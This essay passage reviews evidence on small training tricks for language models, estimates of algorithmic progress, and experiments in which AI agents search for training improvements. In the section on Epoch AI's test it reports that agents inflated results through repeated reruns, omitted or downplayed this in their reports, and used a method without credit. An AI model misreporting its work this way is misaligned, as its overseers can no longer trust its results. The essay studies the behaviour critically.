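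Their solution, mHC, forces the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. It takes exponentials to make all entries positive, then rescales columns and rows in turn 20 times. For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, streams holding 5 and 1 become 4.2 and 1.8, and the total stays at 6. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6. The table gives some scores for the 27-billion-parameter models.

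| Test | Ordinary residuals | Hyper-Connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (BBH) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

mHC ended with a loss 0.021 below the baseline and made training 6.7% slower. If the baseline's loss was about 2, that is a 1% improvement, which corresponds to a speedup of roughly 1.2× by the conversion given earlier. The gain would then be well worth the extra time. The advantage shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

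Both these results and the retest show that plain Hyper-Connections can become unstable, but they differ on whether the method helps while training remains stable. The retest used two streams instead of four and left out the input mixing $A_l$. The missing input mixing is probably not the main reason for the poor result, because when DeepSeek added the parts one at a time, the stream mixing $B_l$ alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and all three parts together lowered it by 0.027. The number of streams, the starting values or the shared learning rate may matter more, but nobody has tested these explanations.

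The evidence for mHC comes from DeepSeek, which invented it, and the scores are reported without their spread across seeds. DeepSeek then used mHC in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and kept a modified version in V4.1. In the modified version, each layer uses mixing weights computed one layer earlier, so a program can read and write the streams once instead of several times. This halves memory traffic during inference. The continued use and further engineering suggest that DeepSeek considers mHC useful.

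### Attention residuals

Moonshot proposed a different replacement for the residual connection. In an ordinary transformer, the input to each layer is the sum of the token embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, so each layer's share shrinks as the network gets deeper. Attention residuals replace the sum with a weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ as

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(q_{l-1}\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)$$

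where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and $q_{l-1}$ is a learned vector. Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so a cheaper version adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and averages over the blocks.

In the 2026 retest, this method raised the loss by 13% and lowered the average score by 6.1 points. A loss increase that large would normally mean that a model was trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

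The method can hardly have caused so large a loss, because it includes the ordinary transformer as a special case. If $q_{l-1}$ is zero, every weight equals $1/l$, and $a_l$ is the ordinary sum divided by $l$. The normalization at the start of the layer removes that factor, so the layer computes the same thing as in the ordinary transformer. The same holds for the block version. A well-trained model with attention residuals should therefore do at least about as well as the baseline. The failure must come from the training settings or from differences in the implementation. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe replacing the residual only after attention layers, whereas the published method also covers the feed-forward layers.

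This argument does not show that attention residuals help, but at least one large model, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), uses the block version. Its developers kept an extra learned scale because it improved results in their experiments.

Developers have replaced the plain residual connection with two different methods. Their choices suggest that it can be improved, but do not indicate which replacement is better.

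### How much adoption proves

Several companies may use the same trick without each having tested it independently. Suppose 10% of tricks work, and a developer is three times as likely to adopt a trick that works as one that does not. One adoption raises the probability that a trick works from 10% to 25%. Four independent adoptions raise it to 90%, but if three of the four companies copied the first, the probability stays at 25%.

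DeepSeek credits OpenAI for the extra term in the softmax and for capping SwiGLU's values, and it took its Muon settings largely from Moonshot. But it changed Muon's iterations, left out QK-Clip and tested its own variants.

Developers also keep old components out of caution. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-V4*, "To minimize risk, we retained many preliminarily validated components and tricks". It admits that this made the architecture complicated and plans to reduce it to the essential parts. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 and V4 to predict more than one future token at a time to improve performance, but dropped this from V4.1's main pretraining. It also left a small convolution out of V4.1's memory module because the gain did not justify the added complexity. DeepSeek also suggests replacing SwiGLU with a function that hardware can compute faster.

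An early choice can also influence later ones. DeepSeek replaced a convolution in its image encoder with a matrix multiplication so that the encoder would work with Muon. After many such adjustments, a competing optimizer would have to beat Muon in a model designed for Muon.

The most serious limitation is survivorship bias. Companies publish the tricks they kept, but rarely how many they tried and rejected. If DeepSeek adopted ten changes, good tricks would be common if it had tested 20 and rare if it had tested 1,000. The finished model would look the same either way, so even knowing every released recipe would not tell us what share of published tricks work.

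Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their best models, and a trick that saves compute is more useful to them if competitors don't have it. The published record therefore understates how many tricks work, even though unpublished failures make the published tricks look more reliable than they are. Retests cannot correct this undercount, because other teams can only retest what someone has published.

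The size of this effect is unknown. Companies do publish some successes. DeepSeek, for example, described two methods it used to stop sudden jumps in the loss, though it says it does not fully understand them. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best closed models by three to six months. Some of that gap may come from differences in computing power and data rather than secret training tricks. But open developers can also learn from closed models' answers, which would narrow the gap without revealing the tricks.

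## How much past efficiency came from small tricks

The recipes of large developers show which tricks lasted, but not how much computation they saved. In the best-known estimate of all algorithmic progress, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), training a language model to a given performance took about 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2014. (Some later work gives the starting year as 2012.) According to later experiments, most of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. If small tricks had produced most of it instead, their high failure rate would matter little.

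### Inferring efficiency from published models

Ho and colleagues did not retrain old models. They collected published results for about 231 of them, recording each model's perplexity on standard test texts, its publication date, its number of parameters $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

$$L = \frac{A}{\big(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\big)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\big(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}\big)^{\beta}}$$

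Here $Y$ is the publication year, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates of progress. Training compute is about $6ND$, so the two rates add. For example, if progress doubles the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12 months, it doubles effective compute every 8 months, because $1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8$.

The preferred fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 22,000× figure extrapolates this trend. Reaching it would take 9.6 years at 8 months per doubling. Over the same period, a doubling time of 4.5 months would give about 50 million×, and 14.3 months would give about 260×. Ho and colleagues warn that their data contain no direct example of a gain of even 10,000×, and that some innovations may help only at large scale. Their method also cannot separate better algorithms from better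 training text.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also pointed out that the formula assumes all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year. A developer with better algorithms may need less data to build a leading model. If so, data seems to help less than it does, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put $\beta$ near 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has $\beta$ in its denominator, so by Whitfill's first rough calculation the estimate is about nine times too high.

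A rate nine times lower would turn 22,000× into about 3×, which is hard to believe because direct experiments find larger gains even in tiny models. The bias could also run the other way, if the developers with the most data have the best algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of that correlation. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the original estimate, accepted that the objection might be devastating. With updated data, it gave an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

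### Small changes, one at a time and together

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains by experiment. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and tried several learning rates for each resulting model. The table, from the paper's November 2026 revision, shows how many times as much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 with each older component.

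| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW | SGD with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Fixed waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm before each layer | LayerNorm before each layer | 1.09× |
| Best learning rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |
| AdamW | Adam | about 1× |

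The comparison of AdamW with Adam is weak evidence about longer runs, because these runs were very short and the standard weight decay setting was only 0.01.

Several small changes to the transformer together improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. The separate gains from modernizing these four components multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. This second comparison adds little new evidence, because both figures include a gain of about 6× from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four changes.

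Such a shortfall can arise when the parts of a recipe work better together. Suppose an old recipe has an efficiency of 1 and a new one, with two changes, has an efficiency of 2. Removing either change lowers efficiency to 1.2, because the other works less well without it. Judged by removal, each change seems to be worth $2/1.2 = 1.67$, and the product of 2.8 overstates the true total of 2. Adding each change separately to the old recipe gives only 1.2, and the product of 1.44 understates the total.

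The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× figure, which is 63% below the predicted 3.55×, comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the four changes together gave 2.7×, which is 24% below the prediction. The gains from the separate changes also come from individual runs, so 2.7× may be the fairer comparison.

In another experiment, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) to a small GPT-2-style model. With about 50 million parameters, the product of the separate gains was 3.65× and the combined gain was 3.48×. With about 110 million, the figures were 1.92× and 1.80×. Multiplying published speedups as if they were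 independent therefore tends to overstate progress, but not always by a factor of nearly three.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for mixture-of-experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×), but the total for tiny models was still only about 76×. To explain the rest, they dropped the assumption that an innovation saves the same share of compute at every scale.

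They define the compute-equivalent gain as a function $f(C)$. A model trained with the old method on compute $C$ performs as well as one trained with the new method on $C/f(C)$. If the reducible loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one, setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

With equal exponents, $f$ is constant and one test at any scale is enough to measure it. With a larger exponent for the new method, the gain grows without limit. For example, with $C$ in units of $10^{15}$ FLOPs, let

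$$L_{\text{old}} - E = 3\,C^{-0.06}$$
$$L_{\text{new}} - E = 3\,C^{-0.09}$$

Then $f(C) = C^{1/3}$. At $10^{15}$ FLOPs the new method has no advantage, but the gain is 10× at $10^{18}$ and 100× at $10^{21}$.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. By the formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Retro transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 1.8, but the modern transformer's gain over the Retro one by only 1.1. They then extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, their figure for 2023. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, so each step's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the sum.

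| Step | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two steps make up $(2.55+0.57)/3.53 = 88\%$ of the total. Mixture-of-experts (2×) and the four small changes (1.33×) together give about the remaining 2.6×. By this estimate, the four small changes account for about 4% of the total, or 11% if their combined gain was 2.7×.

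The rebalancing changed the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The earlier rule, published in 2020, put most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that data should grow about as fast as the model. At $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens under the old rule, and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the new one. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the same formulas give an efficiency gain from the change of only about 1.2×.

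Rebalancing needs no new code and costs nothing to adopt, so it is arguably a training trick itself. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests it took years to find because it mattered little until training runs became very large and because detecting it required many expensive runs.

### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. Epoch AI objects in its reply that the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents can change the result greatly over that range. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, although the two largest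 steps still accounted for most of it.

The total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has also changed between versions. The version that Epoch AI discussed gave more than 20,000× at $10^{23}$ FLOPs, an abstract on the ICML conference site gives 6,930×, and the current version gives 3,360×. The current figure is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× it is meant to explain. The true gap may be wider, because reaching 3,360× takes 11 years at Gundlach and colleagues' annual rate of 2.1×, and 11 years at the rate Ho and colleagues found would give about 93,000×.

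The 352× estimate also depends on the choice of LSTM. The team tuned the LSTM's learning rate and confirmed that two layers did worse than one, but found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs. The LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of each text. If larger LSTMs would have gained more from a longer reach, the measured exponent is too low and 352× is too high. But transformers benefit from texts longer than 128 tokens, so the 128-token limit would make the estimate too low.

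A modernized LSTM does far better than the one Gundlach and colleagues used. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models and found that xLSTM had a lower loss than a Llama-2-style transformer at every compute budget from $2.8\times10^{18}$ to $8.5\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. Several members of the team helped develop xLSTM, and both architectures used a training recipe derived from xLSTM's, so the comparison may favor it. Still, the result makes it unlikely that attention alone explains the 352× gain. The move to transformers also brought in residual connections, normalization and separate feed-forward layers, and xLSTM has feed-forward layers too. Some of these changes were small, and Gundlach and colleagues did not measure them separately, so small tricks may account for part of the largest step.

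The estimate for mixture-of-experts is also disputed. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7× and 20×, both growing with compute. Using 7× would raise the total to about 11,800× and make it even more dependent on scale.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same algorithm. The series' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× gain over dense transformers. Part of the historical trend may therefore come from scaling up old inventions, which matters for forecasts that extend the trend.

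### Better data

The 3,360× figure leaves out improvements in training text. Including the published estimates for datasets and tokenizers would raise it to about 16,000×, fairly close to 22,000×. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the measured progress to data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven public training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tuned the learning rate for most recipes and scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, the newest text gave a 12.0× gain and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain.

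The 3.7× gain is the most direct measurement of the combined effect of the surviving small tricks. The newest recipe includes rotary encoding, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, query and key normalization, and better optimizer settings and initial weights. The gain amounts to 24% a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates a similar rate of about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla rebalancing, though it relies partly on Gundlach and colleagues' results.

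The gains from data and recipes did not multiply either. The combined gain was 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years, which is only a third of what multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give. Patel and Han still say the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

The experiment probably overstates the importance of data for large models. Patel and Han note that small models benefit more from carefully filtered text, while large ones have enough capacity for text of mixed quality. They also argue that newer recipes were mainly valuable for keeping larger runs stable and affordable, which a test at $10^{19}$ FLOPs cannot measure.

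### Changes that look minor in small models

Sanderson and colleagues found that some gains grew with model size and others shrank. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
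| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among all heads, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model less efficient but hardly hurt the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues call these two changes compute-dependent and the others compute-independent. The label "compute-independent" fits poorly, because the gains from layer normalization and rotary encoding shrank considerably.

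The figures for the larger model also conflict with its reported final losses, which were 3.418 for sparse attention and 3.542 for the baseline. By the team's definition, a method that ends below the baseline's loss must have a gain of at least 1, so the 0.96× is probably wrong. Even if it were correct, two model sizes with no repeated seeds would be weak evidence of a trend.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) provides better evidence that a minor change can become more valuable with scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues divided a transformer into three groups of layers. At the boundaries between groups, they normalized each token's vector $h$ and added the first group's output $e$, scaled by $\alpha$, so that $h$ became $\mathrm{Norm}(h) + \alpha e$. This improved the scaling exponent and gave a gain of 1.25× at $10^{20}$ FLOPs.

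Adding layers partway through training helped more. The gain was 1.55× at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and 1.8× at $1.2\times10^{21}$, and Chen and colleagues project 2.7× at $10^{25}$. They tuned the scaling of each architecture separately, and a run with eight times the compute of any used in the fit matched the predicted curve. The projection is still for almost four orders of magnitude more compute than that run used.

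Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of current language models, such as the strong nonlinearity of the softmax, fix the scaling exponents, and that architectural details change only the constants. If they are right, a trick's gain should level off with scale. The rise from 1.55× to 1.8× is small enough that it could come from a slightly worse-tuned baseline at the larger size. Baseline tuning is also at issue in the dispute over whether Muon's speedup shrinks.

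A 1.25× gain measured at a single model size may grow or fade as models get larger. Finding out which requires runs at several sizes with separate tuning at each, and few of the retests in earlier sections had the compute for that. Those retests are therefore better evidence that a trick doesn't help small models than that it wouldn't help much larger ones.

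## Automated searches for training improvements

A published recipe lists only the tricks its developer kept. An automated search can log every attempt, so readers can count how many attempts an improvement takes. Recent searches by AI agents have found real gains, mostly by tuning settings and combining published ideas. There is little evidence yet on whether those gains carry over to much larger models.

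### Architecture search and random search

In neural architecture search, a program chooses how to arrange a network's layers and connections. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared a leading method, ENAS, with random search on two standard tasks, language modeling on Penn Treebank and image classification on CIFAR-10. Random search that stopped weak candidates early did at least as well as ENAS on both. Random search with weight sharing did better still and set a new record for architecture search on Penn Treebank. Weight sharing means training one large network that contains all the candidates and judging each by its part of the shared weights.

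Random search is hard to beat because a modest number of tries usually finds a good candidate. With 300 random architectures, the chance of including at least one from the best 1% is $1-0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$. If people have already restricted the search to good building blocks, the best 1% may all perform about equally well, in which case a cleverer search would improve little on random search.

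Architectures found by search also did poorly in later retests. The Evolved Transformer was slightly worse than the standard transformer in Google's 2021 study, and a carefully tuned LSTM beat a recurrent network designed by automated search.

### Lion, an optimizer found by search

Google researchers applied the same approach to optimizers in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), treating each optimizer as a short program. Their search started from AdamW, repeatedly changed lines of code, trained small models with the results and kept the better programs. Programs that did best on these small tasks often did worse on large ones, so the team retested the best candidates on progressively larger tasks before choosing one.

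The result was Lion. It mixes the current gradient with a running average of past gradients, then keeps only the sign of each entry:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha_t\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every parameter by exactly $\alpha_t$, regardless of the size of its gradient. It stores one running average where Adam stores two, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists this memory saving as Lion's main advantage over Adam.

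The formula also explains why AdamW's settings work poorly for Lion. Every entry of Lion's update has size 1 before the learning rate is applied, while Adam's entries typically have a root mean square of about 0.2. Lion therefore needs a learning rate about five times lower to take steps of the same size. Weight decay shrinks the weights by $\alpha_t\lambda$ per step, so $\lambda$ has to rise by the same factor to keep the decay the same. This roughly matches the best weight decay values in the Stanford retest, which were 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion.

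Lion's later results are mixed. The survey describes it as better than or comparable to the Adam family on several large training tasks. However, its speedup was small in the Stanford retest, and it did worse than AdamW in both AlgoPerf and the fixed-time tests. The search found a working optimizer that saves memory, but not one that trains models much faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

### Autoresearch on nanochat

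In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an AI coding agent work for two days on nanochat, his code for training small chat models. He called the system autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, but gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reported that the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model, where the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

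About 3% of the attempts therefore succeeded, and the 20 changes together made training 1.12 times as fast, an average gain of about 0.6% each. The result on the smaller model would be weak evidence by itself, because about 35 of 700 useless changes would pass a test at the 5% level. The result on the larger model is much better evidence, because a change that helped one model only by luck should not help another. But the 11% saving is for all 20 changes together, so a few of them may do nothing.

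Some of the gains came from repairing the baseline. The agent found that the attention layers lacked a scaling factor and the value embeddings had no regularization, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026). Fixing such omissions is useful, but it won't help a codebase that already has both. By March 14 the leaderboard time had fallen further, to 1.65 hours. Two of the entries are labeled "autoresearch", according to RepoPilot, which summarizes code repositories.

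### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already tuned its code for a long time. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next. Agents built on models such as R1 and o3-mini fell short of the human speedups, even when given a detailed description of the exact code changes.

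By April 2026, the official record history credited AI agents with four of the speedrun's records, each shared with a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in originality, but thought recent human records were not clearly more original. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these four records.

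METR (2026) measured the failures too. It ran six models for up to five days each, starting from the record of 85.56 seconds set in March. Each model had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 on computing. The agents' own logs recorded progress for every model, but when METR reran the solutions at least 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The two best models kept part of their gains, about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The table shows their largest changes, with the speedrun maintainer's verdicts.

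| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule with a larger share for long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention range in the last stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the schedule's end until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Use averaged output weights for the final loss check | 0.5% | Good |
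| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating the feed-forward layers just before the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster data loading | 0.4% | Good |

With the smaller changes included, the estimates add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, so a good part of each model's apparent gain disappeared on retest. The winner's curse would explain this, but so would overlap between the changes.

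GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants and ended with five main changes, four of which the maintainer would accept. That is a success rate below 1%, compared with about 3% on nanochat. The rates are not strictly comparable, because many of GPT-5.5's variants were small adjustments to the same few settings. But a lower rate makes sense for code that people had already improved 78 times, since the success rate depends as much on how well tuned the baseline is as on how good the search is.

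Two human contributors told METR that they, too, had spent most of their hours on ideas that didn't work. From their estimates, METR calculated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor. At that rate, $10,000 of human labor would produce a 4% improvement, well above what the agents achieved. But the estimate leaves out much of the time people spend reading and thinking. If a 1% improvement instead costs $10,000, matching Opus 4.8 would take $14,400 of human labor. METR also considers its setup inefficient, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

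The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Nobody has tested them at a larger scale.

### The same mistakes that people make

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the company Prime Intellect, describes much longer searches, in which agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 trained about 10,000 models in two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours. They worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer, its settings and the initial weights. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Both agents relied heavily on other people's submissions, and staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

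The agents made several of the mistakes that have produced misleading results in published papers. They did not always tune a new optimizer's learning rate before testing it, and in the first run they gave up on Shampoo and SOAP too early. The later record used SOAP for some weight matrices, so at least one of those rejections was wrong. The GPT-5.5 agent sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, which can make a good method look bad. Both agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. A thorough round of removals and retuning later saved about 20 steps, a third of Opus's lead over the human record.

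In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 models on the same task without internet access. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. A solution counted only if its average loss over eight fixed seeds beat the target by a set margin, a rule meant to prevent wins by luck.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
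|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

The models proposed mostly the same ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after a bad result on one seed or took their own bugs as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful normalization because it had scaled it wrongly. The stronger models repeated borderline tests with three seeds, removed parts that no longer helped, and retried old failures after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, which a search that changes one thing at a time would miss.

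One of Kimi K3's failures shows that a more exact formula still has to be tested in training. Muon's standard iteration leaves the update's singular values between about 0.68 and 1.13 after six rounds. Kimi K3 found coefficients that bring them to between 0.999 and 1.001 in exact arithmetic. This did not help, at least at this model size, and the loss rose slightly from 3.2868 to 3.2890.

The ranking also has a selection effect, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours. If the results are normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 48 steps, and the best of three runs would be about 40 steps better than the average run. The 24-step gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence of which is better, but Fable 5's lead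 of almost 200 steps is much harder to explain by luck.

Other tests have given much lower figures. Prime Intellect reports that agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark from the company Intology. Those agents had only about 2.7 days, whereas Fable 5's best run took 8.7 days.

### Finding a new method

None of the 18 models invented a fundamentally new optimizer. Prime Intellect had tested this more directly in its May experiment by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check. Under that requirement, the agents never improved on the baseline.

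Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could match a training method invented by humans (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

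On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it slowed training considerably, and at equal training time, the part that counted as a legitimate improvement achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that part seems to have been copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show awareness that this was misleading. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report entirely. Human researchers can also report the best of many runs, but here the logs provide proof.

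Tests of newer models did not answer the question, because the models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, but did not acknowledge that source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Even a capable agent can thus conclude that a working method fails because it implemented the method imperfectly. People can make the same mistake, so their failed retests should also be interpreted with caution.

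Training agents to find better ideas may make them less original. Stash's *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself* summarizes *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, in which an evolutionary search that tested its ideas by running them beat human experts at both GRPO training and NanoGPT pretraining. Reinforcement learning worked less well than the evolutionary search. The number of sampled ideas that were versions of two standard solutions rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 after 68 rounds of training.

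Agents also have trouble changing course in open-ended projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that two agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day. When criticized, they added caveats and continued in the same unpromising direction.

These experiments may understate what agents contribute inside AI companies, where they work alongside researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from a METR investigation that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Agents could do that by writing code and running experiments faster, even if people still supply most of the new ideas.

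## What the failures imply for the supply of cheap improvements

If many simple training improvements remain undiscovered, AI systems that outpace human researchers could find them quickly. These undiscovered improvements are called an algorithmic overhang. One argument for a large overhang is based on simple tricks that were discovered surprisingly late, but it includes only tricks that worked and leaves out the many attempts that failed.

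### Simple ideas that came late

A companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives three examples. Researchers proposed neural networks in 1943, but about six decades passed before anyone scaled the initial weights to keep the numbers in later layers a reasonable size. They first tried the sigmoid as the activation function, although $\max(0,x)$ works much better. The idea of taking larger steps when tiny gradients keep pointing the same way seems to have first appeared in print in 2012.

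Changing the activation function can matter a lot, even though it takes only one line of code. The slope of the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, is never more than 1/4. A gradient that passes back through ten sigmoid layers is multiplied by ten such slopes, which shrink it to at most $0.25^{10}$, or about a millionth, of its original size unless large weights compensate. The slope of $\max(0,x)$ is 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the gradient there.

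The page also warns that humanity may not find in time the insights it needs to build superintelligence safely, because even when a solution looks obvious in retrospect, "sometimes the field stumbles along for decades without it". It does not claim that many such solutions remain to be found, or that a faster researcher could find them soon.

Other works come closer to those claims. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes describes a school of thought that expects "a very large collection of algorithmic improvements" for any machine learning task, though he doesn't name its members. In this view, the improvements would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take many thousands of person-years to find.

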